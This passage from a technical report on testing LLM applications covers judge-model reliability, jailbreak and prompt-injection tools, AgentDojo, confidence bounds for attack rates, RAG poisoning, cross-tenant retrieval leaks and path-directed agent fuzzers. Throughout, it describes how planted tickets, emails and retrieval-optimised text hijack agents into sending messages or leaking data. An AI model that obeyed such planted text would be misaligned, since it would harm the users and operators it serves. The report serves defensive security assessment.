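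In the University of Washington master's thesis *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Jannawar (2026) checked GPT-4o as a judge on 91 records. Two security professionals independently labelled each record as a success, a possible success or a failure, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 94.5% of them. The judge never labelled a success as a failure or the reverse. The percentage is not corrected for chance agreement, so it is not comparable with the kappa.

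This kind of check also can't confirm that a leak happened. Jannawar gave the professionals the prompt, the model's reply and a definition of success, but nothing from the server. If the model had made up a plausible password, the judge and both professionals could all have recorded a leak when none had occurred.

Judge errors distort results most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts really succeed, and the judge catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990. It will flag about 30 attempts as successes, and about 20 of those will be wrong. Testers can find the false positives by checking each flagged attempt against the logs. Adding a second judge helps less if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

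### Where the attacks come from

The simplest source of attacks is a fixed collection of prompts. NVIDIA's open-source scanner garak sends sets of prepared prompts, called probes, to a model and runs detectors over the replies. A few probes generate new attacks during the run, but most repeat the same text every time, which makes garak good for checking whether a new version of an application resists attacks less well than the last. However, its probes aren't designed for the shop's email tool, and developers can tune their defences to the prompts because anyone can download them.

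PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework, suits multi-turn attacks. A tester can script a conversation that begins harmlessly and escalates, have the tool translate or encode each message, and attach a scorer to the replies. PyRIT can also use an attacker model to write each new message in response to the last reply. With either tool, the shop's testers would have to write their own check of the test mailbox, because an off-the-shelf scorer for harmful text cannot detect a delivered email.

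Jannawar's thesis compares a fixed collection of prompts with attacks that evolve. He built three versions of a test application: a baseline, one with a hardened system prompt, and one that also searched documents. The fixed collection had 279 prompts taken from hacking contests, an industry red-teaming competition and research papers. The evolving attack started from ten jailbreak prompts. A program scored each reply and kept the most successful prompts, and GPT-4o rewrote those to improve on their weakest scores. At the default of 20 prompts per generation, three to five generations take only 60 to 100 attempts. Jannawar reports that this many attempts produced what he calls breakthroughs against targets that had resisted every prompt in the fixed collection.

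A breakthrough is a reply that scores at least 0.85 out of 1. A reply earns points for containing no refusal phrases (30%), matching patterns such as passwords or system prompts (25%), containing words that suggest compliance (20%), differing from earlier replies (10%), matching patterns the operator has supplied (10%) and being long (5%). A reply can therefore score 0.90 without matching any of the operator's patterns, and a long, compliant answer containing an invented password might qualify.

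The comparison also uses a different scorer for each attack. GPT-4o judged the replies to the fixed collection, while the keyword score flagged the evolving attack's breakthroughs. The thesis's diagram of the process also includes a judge model, but the breakthrough log records only the generation, the prompt and the score. Jannawar ran the evolving attack once per version and treats the outcome as proof that such breakthroughs can happen. A single run per version gives no basis for estimating how often they would happen.

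Some companies now have an agent run the whole test. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a study by the security firm Dreadnode, in which one operator stated goals in plain language and an agent chose the attacks, ran them and scored the results. The agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a success rate of 85%. Dreadnode says an assessment across all attack types and harm categories would take closer to days than hours.

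The 85% figure warrants more caution. Llama Scout is a mid-size open model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current frontier models. The study's 68 goals concerned harmful content and bias, so a successful attack only produced text and did not send an email or issue a refund. The same model, Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5, wrote the attacks and judged them. Dreadnode chose it because more cautious models refused some of the work, and a refusal by the attacking agent can make it look as if the target resisted an attack that was never tried.

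Dreadnode has not formally compared its agent with expert human testers. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of the paper's authors and a co-creator of PyRIT, told Help Net Security that skilled people are still better at long-horizon reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and new kinds of exploit. People can also work in large numbers. The public competition on indirect prompt injection, which the security company Gray Swan designed with government institutes and several AI developers, drew more than 272,000 attempts, and participants succeeded against every model. But nobody can hire the same crowd again for each new release, and after the competition its attacks can be replayed only as another fixed collection.

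### AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a public benchmark that scores agents by their actions. It simulates the tools of an office worker, a bank customer, a traveller and a Slack user, and fills them with invented data. Each test pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's task, such as sending money to a different account. The attacker's instructions are in text the agent has to read. When the agent finishes, a program inspects the simulated environment, for instance by looking for the attacker's payment in the list of transactions.

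The program also checks whether the agent completed the user's task, because an agent that did nothing would otherwise look secure. *CounterSteer* (2026), which tests a defence on five open models, reports that Llama-3.1-8B completed only 13 to 15 of 56 AgentDojo tasks without any attack, too few to separate good defences from bad ones. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the TaintP2X team) show that training a model to resist attacks can also reduce the number of tasks it completes. After they trained the same Llama model against one set of attacks, its worst attack success rate on 40 difficult tests was 15%, but the number of ordinary tasks it completed had fallen from 39 to 15 out of 97.

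Recent AgentDojo results vary widely. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that fixed attacks succeeded less than half a percent of the time, on average, against two small models trained with a method developed by He and colleagues. Attackers who could rewrite their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the difficult tests. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that its automated attacker succeeded in 68.2% of scenarios on a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, while CtH, a rival attacker trained with rewards for successful attacks, succeeded in 84.1%. An AgentDojo score therefore means very little unless it is reported with the model, the defence, the attack and the number of tries.

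These results all come from open models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of business tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, claims the highest attack success rates on frontier models from every provider. Because PromptArmor advertises the benchmark by how often its attacks work, the rates better indicate what a capable attacker can achieve than how often an ordinary one would succeed.

AgentDojo can help the shop choose a model, but it does not test whether the shop's search returns planted tickets or whether its email tool accepts any address. The testers could reuse its design by writing their own pairs of tasks and a program that checks the mailbox and the refund ledger.

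### Two agent designs over 3,250 cases

Testers need to change one thing at a time to find out why one agent is easier to attack than another. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), an October study of 14 models, combines this method with adaptive attacks. Jannawar likewise changed only the system prompt between his baseline and hardened versions.

Gasmi and colleagues tried to isolate the way an agent connects to its tools. In the function-calling design, the agent's own code holds the tool definitions and runs the tools. In the MCP design, separate servers run them. The team gave both designs the same language models and equivalent tools, and ran every case three times. Attacks succeeded in 73.5% of cases with function calling and 62.59% with MCP, which seems to favour MCP. The picture changes when the cases are split by target:

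| Design | Attacks on the model | Attacks on the surrounding software |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 59% | 87.98% |
| MCP | 68.28% | 57% |

Each overall figure is almost exactly the plain average of the two columns. MCP did worse than function calling against attacks on the model, such as prompt injection, and much better against attacks on the software, which include intercepting traffic between components and adding unauthorised tools. The outsider in path A has only a ticket form and cannot intercept anything, so the left-hand column is the relevant one for that attacker, and function calling did better there. The overall ranking would also have reversed if attacks on the model had made up more than about 77% of the test set.

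Gasmi and colleagues' results for long chains of attacks are harder to accept. They define a chain's success rate as the product of its steps' probabilities, each conditional on the previous steps succeeding. Since no probability exceeds 1, a five-step chain should succeed no more often than its first step. Yet in one function-calling setup the reported rate rises from 35% for one step to 95% for five. Perhaps the longer chains began with stronger attacks, or the judge counted partial progress as success. The paper also gives two different rates for simple attacks on function calling, 56% and 45.3%, and two for MCP, 60% and 38.7%. The contrast between the two kinds of target may well be real, but the exact percentages are not reliable enough to report to a buyer.

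### What a given number of attempts can show

One delivered email proves that path A works on the tested version of the assistant, with that model and those settings, even if later attempts fail. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the path does not work, because it covers only the attack, effort and configuration that the testers tried.

A recorded failure may not even show that the attack was ineffective. Jannawar warns that if requests arrive faster than the target accepts them, the target returns errors, which his scoring program counts as unsuccessful attacks. Gasmi and colleagues guarded against this kind of mistake by including configurations they knew to be vulnerable. If an attack fails there too, the test is probably at fault.

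Suppose the test works and 100 independent attempts all fail. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of succeeding, the probability of 100 failures is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

A true success rate of about 3% is therefore still possible at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after $n$ failures and no successes is $3/n$, so ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 failures. The same rule applies to judge models. Even if all 91 of Jannawar's records had been clear successes or failures and the judge had never confused the two, its true error rate could still be about 3%.

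*CounterSteer* gives a 95% Wilson interval with every count, including the zeros. For zero successes in 100, the upper limit is 3.7%. For the ten emails delivered in the test of path A, the interval runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. A retest with six delivered emails in 100 sessions would fall within that range, so it would be poor evidence that a new defence had helped.

A low success rate is little comfort when the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds 6% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is

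$$1 - (1 - 0.06)^{20} \approx 0.71.$$

Testers could truthfully report that an attack on the same assistant has a 6% chance of succeeding in one attempt or a 71% chance of succeeding within 20. Research papers use both measures. *AutoPI* counts a scenario as broken if any of several attempts works, so its 68.2% cannot be compared with a per-attempt rate. For the shop, the 20-attempt figure is more realistic, because anyone can submit 20 tickets.

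### When attempts repeat one another

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true of attacks on an LLM application. If the 100 failed tickets used ten techniques in ten wordings each, and all the wordings of a technique succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively made only ten attempts, and the upper limit rises from 3% to 26%. Real wordings are less closely linked than that, so the true limit would lie between the two.

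Correlation between tries can also make the 71% too high. For example, a planted ticket might always work for 6% of customer questions and never for the rest. The average would still be 6%, but twenty tries with the same question would have only a 6% chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, may improve with every ticket and do better than 71%.

He et al. studied how repetition affects large collections of attacks. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. Both collected roughly 20 working attacks for every task broken, so the totals overstate the number of separate weaknesses.

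The team then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse, with attacks succeeding at most 47.5% of the time, compared with at most 27.5% for the other copy. The team repeated the comparison with a second training method and a second model, and the larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four settings.

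The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a bigger collection trains a safer agent, but only weak evidence that it trains a more vulnerable one. There were only 40 test tasks, and Zorz notes that the team chose them because simple attacks had already worked on the unprotected model. The main result is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, a difference that falls short of the usual 5% significance level if the two runs are treated as independent samples. In the other three settings, the difference was one or two tasks, and in one of them it went the other way.

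He and colleagues also looked for repetition directly. An LLM described how each working attack redirected the agent, and the team condensed the descriptions into a list of basic strategies. Another LLM step then rated, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained a set of unseen attacks. If an automated attacker keeps finding new strategies, its score should rise as its collection grows. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two of nine rounds. Both attackers earn a bonus for variety, but the bonus depends on wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already found that it could earn the bonus by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The scores are only rough estimates of coverage because they rely on an LLM's reading of each attack and on a single set of unseen attacks.

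*PI-Hunter* (2026) also found low diversity in five existing attack methods, which it tested on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their instructions scored between 0.03 and 0.17 for diversity, compared with 0.53 to 0.68 for its own method. In *AutoPI*'s comparison, CtH had the higher success rate but succeeded with only 21 of 34 known techniques, whereas *AutoPI*'s attacker succeeded with 31. An attacker needs only one technique that works, so CtH may be the better guide to how easily someone could break in. Developers who want to know what to fix would learn more from *AutoPI*'s attacker because it succeeds with a wider range of techniques.

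The shop's testers should therefore report how many different techniques they tried as well as how many tickets they submitted. If most of the tickets were rewordings, the number of techniques is the safer basis for an upper limit.

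## Tests on applications that retrieve documents

The 100-session test of path A recorded whether the search returned the planted ticket, but not why. Several pieces of code determine that result, and a fault in any of them can let planted text through or show a customer someone else's document.

### From the ticket form to the model's input

When an outsider submits a ticket, the application takes in the text (ingestion) and cuts it into passages (splitting). It stores the passages in an index, usually with an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. When a customer asks a question, the search finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's (retrieval). Another program may reorder them (ranking), and the application copies the top few into the model's input (insertion).

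| Stage | Who can influence it | Whose permissions should apply | What testers should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Anyone who submits a ticket; staff who write articles | The author's | Author, version, text before and after cleaning |
| Splitting | The author, through length and layout | Those of the original document | Which passage holds the planted text; each passage's owner label |
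| Indexing | Anyone with write access to the index | The indexing service's | Times of addition and deletion; embedding model version |
| Retrieval | The customer, through the question | The logged-in customer's | Query, identity, every passage found and its score |
| Ranking | Authors whose wording the ranker favours | The logged-in customer's | Order before and after; passages dropped |
| Insertion | Authors of the remaining passages | The logged-in customer's | Exact text and its position |

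Testers who load a planted text straight into the index bypass any cleaning done at ingestion. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) presents a benchmark for web content that runs from ingestion to the final answer, so testers can compare defences such as HTML sanitising. Splitting a ticket into passages can also break an attack by accident, if the part that resembles the customer's question lands in one passage and the attacker's instructions in another.

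The index itself needs protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a trust boundary because someone who has an embedding can reconstruct most of the text it was made from. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI systems, calls for a record of each retrieval with the query, the identity of the user or agent, the permission decision and the reason for it, and the ID and version of every source.

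Such records also show whether an unsuccessful attack ever reached the model. In a trace from *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), a user asked about the week's meetings, and the planted text was in the results of a contact lookup. The agent answered from the calendar without calling the lookup, so it never received the planted text.

### Falsehoods, instructions and forbidden documents

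A planted ticket can contain false information, such as a refund period the shop doesn't offer, and the model may pass it on to a customer. It can instead contain instructions, as in path A, and the harm then depends on the tools the model can use. The search can also return a document the customer has no right to see. This is an authorisation fault, like the one in path C, and it can happen even when nobody has planted anything and the model has worked as intended.

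Each failure needs its own test because a fix for one may leave the others in place. A model that ignored every planted instruction would still answer from another customer's ticket if the search supplied it. Permission checks don't protect against planted text in a document the customer is allowed to read. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, adds that a model can combine harmless fragments into something sensitive, which an identity check before retrieval cannot prevent.

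### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack that plants false information in the document store. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds a few texts to the store. For the attack to work, the search must return a planted text for that question (the retrieval condition), and the text must lead the model to the wrong answer (the generation condition). Each planted text has two parts, one for each condition. In the main setting, the attacker cannot read the store or query either the search or the model, but knows the exact question.

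PoisonedRAG took 100 questions from each of three public collections and planted five texts per question. The search returned five texts at a time, so the planted texts could make up all the results. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions in a store of 2.7 million texts, 99% in one of 5.2 million and 91% in one of 8.8 million. In a 21-million-text copy of Wikipedia, it succeeded on 94% to 100%. A large store gave little protection because a planted text only has to rank above the other texts about the same question.

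Variants of the attack show why both conditions matter. In the 2.7-million-text store, when the attacker's texts only repeated the question, the search always returned them, but only 3% of the answers were the attacker's. When the texts contained only the false claim, they made up about half of what the search returned, and 69% of the attacks succeeded.

The five planted texts also helped the attack by displacing clean ones. When only one of the five retrieved texts was planted, success fell to between 44% and 54%. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) claims that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer. These figures may still be consistent with that claim, since the four clean texts did not necessarily contain the correct answer.

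Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the answer contained the attacker's chosen words, and their human check gave similar rates. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found a much larger gap when they planted one passage per question and used Llama-3-8B. Out of 100 answers, 60 contained the words, but a judge model classified only 35 as endorsing the claim and nine as uncertain. An answer can quote a false claim in order to reject it. They also keep each question's answer from a clean store and rerun the poisoned case without the planted passage. If the wrong answer disappears, it depended on that passage. The shop's testers could run the same comparison with a planted ticket.

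### What has changed since PoisonedRAG

Newer experiments focus more on harmful actions, and several measure retrieval separately. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary planted instructions were never retrieved for natural questions in 11 collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. With a short added prefix, optimised through repeated queries to the embedding model, the text was retrieved almost every time. The attacker needs access to the same embedding model, which is easy to get if the application uses a commercial one, and the attack can cost as little as $0.21 per question. In one complete attack, a single email caused a group of GPT-4o agents to leak server login keys in about 80% of trials. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the 80% figure is likely to become outdated sooner than the retrieval result.

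Chang and colleagues also report that repeating the customer's question in the planted text helps only modestly, whereas it worked very well for Zou and colleagues. The reason for the difference is unclear, but Zou and colleagues' false claims were only about 30 words long, and a longer set of instructions may resemble the question less even with the question included.

A real attacker would rarely know a customer's exact words. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a question an attacker needs to know to get a planted document retrieved. They used a store of 5,183 scientific documents and a hybrid search that combined word matching with a simple measure of meaning. For each of 162 long questions, they planted five documents containing two random words from the question. At least one planted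 document reached the top ten results for 39.5% of the questions, and with four words the figure rose to 89.5%. Customers who write to a shop use a small vocabulary, so an outsider could probably guess four words of a common complaint.

In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), by contrast, switching from embeddings alone to hybrid search cut its attack's retrieval success from 38% to zero. Hybrid search is not a general defence, though, because its word matching ranks texts higher when they reuse the question's words, as Sung and colleagues' planted texts did.

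*Semantic Chameleon* also ran 15 attack scenarios on each of five models. The attacks succeeded in 60% of scenarios on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 47% to 53% on three OpenAI models including GPT-5.3, and 93.3% on Llama 4. With only 15 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for Claude runs from about 36% to 80%, which is too wide to rank Claude against the OpenAI models. In *PoisonedRAG*, GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer to more than 90% of questions, but the two papers' attacks differ too much for the lower rates in *Semantic Chameleon* to show that models have become more resistant.

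A model may not obey an injected instruction even when the application retrieves it. Zhou, Jing and Qian (2026), in *SearchInject*, followed 104 cases through to the model's answer and confirmed no hijacks, even without their defence. They therefore rightly do not claim that the defence reduced successful attacks.

### Searches that ignore permissions

A search ranks passages by relevance, regardless of who may read them. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested this on an index shared by three invented tenants (groups with separate data on the same infrastructure), each with 100 documents. They ran 300 probes in which a user from one tenant asked about another tenant's subject. Adding a permission check reduced the share of probes that returned at least one forbidden passage from 98–100% to zero.

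Of 90 prompt injections, 62% to 80% retrieved forbidden passages without the check, and none did with it. Plain questions leaked more often without the check, at 98% to 100%. That range does not measure how often everyday use would leak, because every probe aimed at another tenant's documents.

The result of zero rests on the stated assumptions that the login system identifies the tenant correctly, the ownership labels are correct and don't change, and the database applies the filters it receives. Arceo and Narsing also got zero when the user's own software called the checked search, but that software, if compromised, could call an unchecked search instead. Testers should therefore send requests directly to the search service as well as through the chat window.

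The permission check can come before or after ranking. If the code fetches a fixed number of passages and then discards the forbidden ones, other tenants' documents can fill the places. In Arceo and Narsing's test, nothing leaked, but recall, the share of relevant passages that the search finds, fell from 1.000 with 100 passages in the store to 0.002 with 50,000. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) found no such loss, probably because only eight distracting items competed for 20 places. In the same experiment, retrieval without permission checks put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 model inputs, while checking permissions before ranking put in none.

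*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites work by Namboothiri in which fetching text before checking permissions exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. This seems to contradict Arceo and Narsing's figure of zero, but Namboothiri may have counted what the application fetched rather than what remained after the check. Testers should record both, because fetched text can end up in a log or cache even if the model never receives it. Shared caches can also leak on their own. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes an attack that recovered large parts of other users' queries from a shared cache.

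Even metrics with the same name can measure different things. Arceo and Narsing's "cross-tenant leakage rate" counts probes that return a forbidden passage, whereas *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) uses the name for how often the system discloses information across tenants. A model that received a forbidden passage but didn't mention it would fail the first measure and pass the second.

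The shop is a single tenant with many customers, so a check that only separates it from other companies would leave every customer's tickets open to every search. Limiting each customer's searches to their own tickets would close that leak and also stop paths A and B, because the outsider's ticket would no longer appear in anyone else's results. However, the assistant could no longer use other customers' solved problems unless staff rewrote them as help articles.

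Some services add random noise to the search so that no single account learns much about the index. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) shows that the privacy loss for $k$ cooperating accounts grows with $\sqrt{k}$. For 25 accounts, the loss would be roughly five times what is promised for one, so a test from a single login can understate it.

### Calculating path A in stages

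Suppose that, in a full copy of the shop's store, the search returns the planted ticket for 60% of relevant questions. The model follows the ticket in 20% of those cases, and the application sends the email in half of the cases where the model follows it. The overall rate is

$$0.60 \times 0.20 \times 0.50 = 0.06.$$

The 6% rate applies to questions on the ticket's subject. If one customer question in 50 concerns that subject, the rate over all questions is 0.12%. Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chances.

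| Test | Retrieved | Followed | Sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy of the store | 60% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Ticket inserted into the model's input | Skipped | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Store of five documents, search returns five | 100% | 20% | 50% | 10% |

The 10% is the correct success rate once the ticket has been retrieved, but it is misleading when testers report it as the rate for the whole path. If the real search returned the ticket for only 3% of relevant questions, both shortcuts would still give 10%, while the true rate would be 0.3%. Chang and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for such shortcuts, including the use of a store that contained only the malicious text.

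Inserting the ticket directly, instead of having the search retrieve it, can also distort the later stages of a test. PoisonedRAG succeeded about twice as often when all five retrieved texts were planted as when only one was. Testers who insert the ticket this way should also include the passages that the search would normally return.

Inserting the ticket directly is still useful because a full test leaves few cases for the later stages. Out of 100 sessions, 60 would contain the ticket, and the model would follow it in 12 and send the email in six. The 95% interval for the last stage, six out of 12, runs from about 25% to 75%. Several hundred sessions with the ticket already in place would narrow that interval, but the testers would need to measure retrieval separately.

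*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest public experiment to path A, a contest in which 839 participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message. The setting is realistic because the EchoLeak flaw also began with an email. The organisers logged separately whether the search returned the email, whether it got past the defences and whether the model called the email tool with the right arguments. About 29,000 distinct texts triggered the tool, but about 3,000 of those also evaded the defences.

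Two of the contest's four levels always put the attacker's email into the model's input. In the other two, a search had to pick it from a small synthetic mailbox. The search returned the ten most relevant emails, so this was much easier than getting into the top ten results from a company's archive. When the organisers replayed attacks on other models, 58% succeeded on GPT-4o and 47% on GPT-5 mini. They also had a model write 500 new attacks based on strategies from the contest's second phase, which used only the levels without a search. Ninety of these attacks worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2.

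### Copied stores and live ones

Experiments usually use fixed collections, but the shop's collection changes every day as staff edit articles and customers submit tickets. PoisonedRAG, for example, used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. A new help article could push the planted ticket out of the results, and a deletion could bring it back. The 60% therefore describes the shop's collection on the day it was copied. Testers can repeat the measurement on copies from different dates and report how far the ticket's score was from the cut-off, since a ticket that only just made the list could drop out the next day.

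Results from a synthetic store are even weaker evidence about retrieval. In *Semantic Chameleon*, the search returned none of three texts that the attacker had prepared for a different collection, but all three tuned to the collection under test. Three texts are very few, but the result fits how search works, since each text competes with similar texts to be returned. A synthetic store can still test the code. If the ingestion program fails to remove hidden text, or the filter lets through a wrongly labelled document, a live system that uses the same code will have the same fault.

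Such tests can miss problems caused by wrong labels because testers usually give every synthetic document the right owner. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that some retrieval defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document labels are wrong. Testers can check a sample of live labels against the shop's main database, or deliberately corrupt some labels in the copy.

Timing faults are harder to reproduce. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, trace both stale data and leaks between tenants to storing the search index separately from the main database. Until the two synchronise, the search may return a ticket that a customer has already deleted. A snapshot does not reproduce this delay. To measure it, testers can put a harmless marker document in the live store, revoke a test account's permission to read it, and time how long the search keeps returning it to that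 account.

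## Experiments in which attack paths direct the tests

Before the testers attacked path A, an analyst told them where it started, what it required and where it ended, so they knew which ticket to plant, what to ask the assistant and which mailbox to watch. Several research teams have built programs that test agents this way, handling everything from finding the path to checking for harm.

The programs grew out of fuzzing, in which a tester feeds software large numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures. Directed fuzzing aims the inputs at a chosen place in the code, and greybox fuzzing uses some information from inside the running software to choose the next ones. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies both ideas to LLM agents. Its tool, AgentFuzz, extracts chains of function calls that lead to dangerous operations and uses an LLM to write and revise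 prompts that might trigger them. The vulnerabilities AgentFuzz found have received 23 CVE IDs, which identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.

Four more tools followed in 2026. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan et al., 2026) looks for flaws that arise when an agent passes data through several tools. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang et al., 2026) tests MCP servers. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) presents TrustProbe, which tests how agents handle skills, installable packages of instructions and code that a third party may have written. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen et al., 2026) audits coding agents for a wider range of weaknesses than the other three, so it comes closest to a full security assessment.

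### How a path becomes a test

These testing tools all follow much the same procedure, which starts with a search of the code for candidate paths. ChainFuzzer begins at tools that contain a dangerous operation and works backward. It links two tools if the output of one can serve as the input of the other, or if one stores something that the other may read later. Many of the resulting chains make no sense as a task, so an LLM discards those that no user would plausibly need. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand and found that every link was real in 183.

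A tester with a limited budget has to decide which paths to try first. TrustProbe reorders its tests as it runs, giving higher priority to those whose last attempt came close to the sensitive operation and lower priority to those it has already tried often.

The test also needs a task that leads the agent along the path. For the support assistant, a customer's question about the subject of the planted ticket is enough, because the agent has to search to answer it. The harmful text has to enter through a channel that a real attacker could use, which for path A is the ticket form.

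Testers need to define success before the test starts. TrustProbe puts a unique marker in the attacker's text and checks whether the agent called the sensitive operation, whether the marker appeared in the values passed to it, and whether the call went through the functions the analysis had predicted. Meeting all three conditions shows that the attacker's text influenced the call, but not that it caused harm, so Wang and colleagues check separately for an effect, such as a changed test file or a request arriving at a server they control.

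The reason an attempt failed should feed back into the analysis. VIPER-MCP distinguishes an agent that chose the wrong tool from one that chose the right tool but passed it a harmless value. It gives each attempt two scores from 0 to 10, one for the tool choice and one for the value passed. It revises attempts differently for each problem, since a change that fixes one can easily undo progress on the other.

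Guardrails cause some of the failures. A model may refuse a test input or quietly correct it, and the tools then revise the input and try again. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, a server expected a project number but didn't check that it had received one. When a test supplied something else, the agent replaced it with a proper number, so the missing check stayed hidden until the next revision. Revising the input is reasonable because the flaw is in the server, and another model might pass the bad value through. But validating a vulnerability this way may take many attempts, and an assessor should report how many.

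In ChainFuzzer's tests on 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, the original input worked in 18.2% of trials and revised inputs in 88.6%. The second figure was bound to be high, because the sample came from vulnerabilities that the full tool, including its input revisions, had already confirmed.

### Getting the agent to follow the path

Knowing an attack path helps little if the agent doesn't follow it, so ChainFuzzer compares a recording of each run with the intended chain. When the two differ, an LLM identifies the cause, such as a missing file that a later step needed, and edits the part of the prompt responsible. A prompt passes once the agent has completed the chain five times in a row.

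Wu and colleagues tested this on 200 chains with ten runs each. The agent completed the chain in 27.05% of runs with the first version of the prompt and in 95.45% after the repairs. The share of prompts that worked five times in a row rose from 9.5% to 92.5%. Without the repairs, nearly three quarters of the runs would have ended before testing anything, and a careless tester might have recorded them as failed attacks.

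However, the 95.45% does not measure how often an agent would take these paths in ordinary use. ChainFuzzer's prompts tell the agent step by step which tools to use and in what order. A customer who asks the support assistant about a late parcel gives no such instructions. The shop's testers could use a step-by-step prompt to find out what the code allows once the assistant is on path A, but they would still need ordinary customer questions to measure the attack success rate.

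The first version of a test also matters a great deal. Of the 104 vulnerabilities that TrustProbe found, 75 came from its first attempts and 29 from later revisions. When the team replaced the first attempts with a general template that ignored the path, the whole run yielded only 44.2% as many vulnerabilities. Sun and colleagues got a similar result when they removed the step that identifies which of a server's tools contains the suspicious code. Without it, VIPER-MCP succeeded on 85 of 130 vulnerable servers instead of 120. Both results support using paths to direct tests.

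One of ChainFuzzer's own comparisons is less informative, because a program that doesn't look for chains could hardly find vulnerabilities that need more than one tool. Without the step that finds chains, ChainFuzzer's total fell from 365 vulnerabilities to 63, exactly the number in the full result that need only one tool.

### Why the totals are not comparable

The table gives the main counts for the four tools from 2026. A dash means that the main results include no such figure.

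| Tool | Targets | Paths found | Paths reached | Vulnerabilities validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainFuzzer | 20 applications | 2,388 | 2,213 | 365 |
| VIPER-MCP | 39,884 repositories | – | – | 106 |
| TrustProbe | 11 agents | 1,566 | 1,150 | 104 |
| AgentLens | 5 agents | 70 | – | 44 |

These counts are not a sound basis for ranking the tools. ChainFuzzer counts a chain as reached if a prompt for it worked five times in a row, whereas TrustProbe only requires the agent to reach the sensitive operation. AgentLens reports 70 paths after removing duplicates, and the other tools group their paths differently. The targets also differ. ChainFuzzer's applications contain 998 tools in total, while many of the repositories that VIPER-MCP scanned are small servers with little to exploit.

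"Validated" also means different things in different papers. For command injection, where an attacker gets a program to run a command, ChainFuzzer requires only that text influenced by the attacker reaches the function that runs commands. For the 106 vulnerabilities in its large scan, VIPER-MCP requires an observable effect, such as the contents of a forbidden file appearing in the reply. TrustProbe counts each path separately, so one fix could remove several of its 104 vulnerabilities. Sun and colleagues report 67 CVE IDs for their findings. Wu and colleagues report no CVE IDs or confirmation by developers, so ChainFuzzer's total is supported only by the team's own checks.

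Still, 302 of the 365 vulnerabilities ChainFuzzer found needed more than one tool. The exact share depends on how the team counted, but a tester who tried each tool separately would have missed most of the vulnerabilities and would also miss path A.

### AgentLens's graph and its ranking of paths

AgentLens reads an agent's code and configuration and draws a graph whose nodes are the agent's components, such as a tool or the function that calls the model. The edges show which components call, control or pass data to one another. AgentLens then attaches known or suspected weaknesses to the nodes. Some come from public vulnerability reports about similar components. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, finds others by searching the source code with ten sets of instructions based on OWASP's list of risks for agentic applications.

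The graph also records each guardrail's location and the rule it enforces. In ATAG, the attack-graph tool described earlier, adding even a weak sanitiser can delete a path. AgentLens improves on this by keeping the path and testing it with the sanitiser switched on.

AgentLens finds paths by following the edges from every point where outside content enters to every security-critical operation. It drops paths that lie entirely within longer ones. If several paths share a start, an end and the same weaknesses, it keeps only one. This grouping ignores guardrails, so it could discard an unguarded route and keep a guarded one.

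Each remaining path $p$ gets a priority score:

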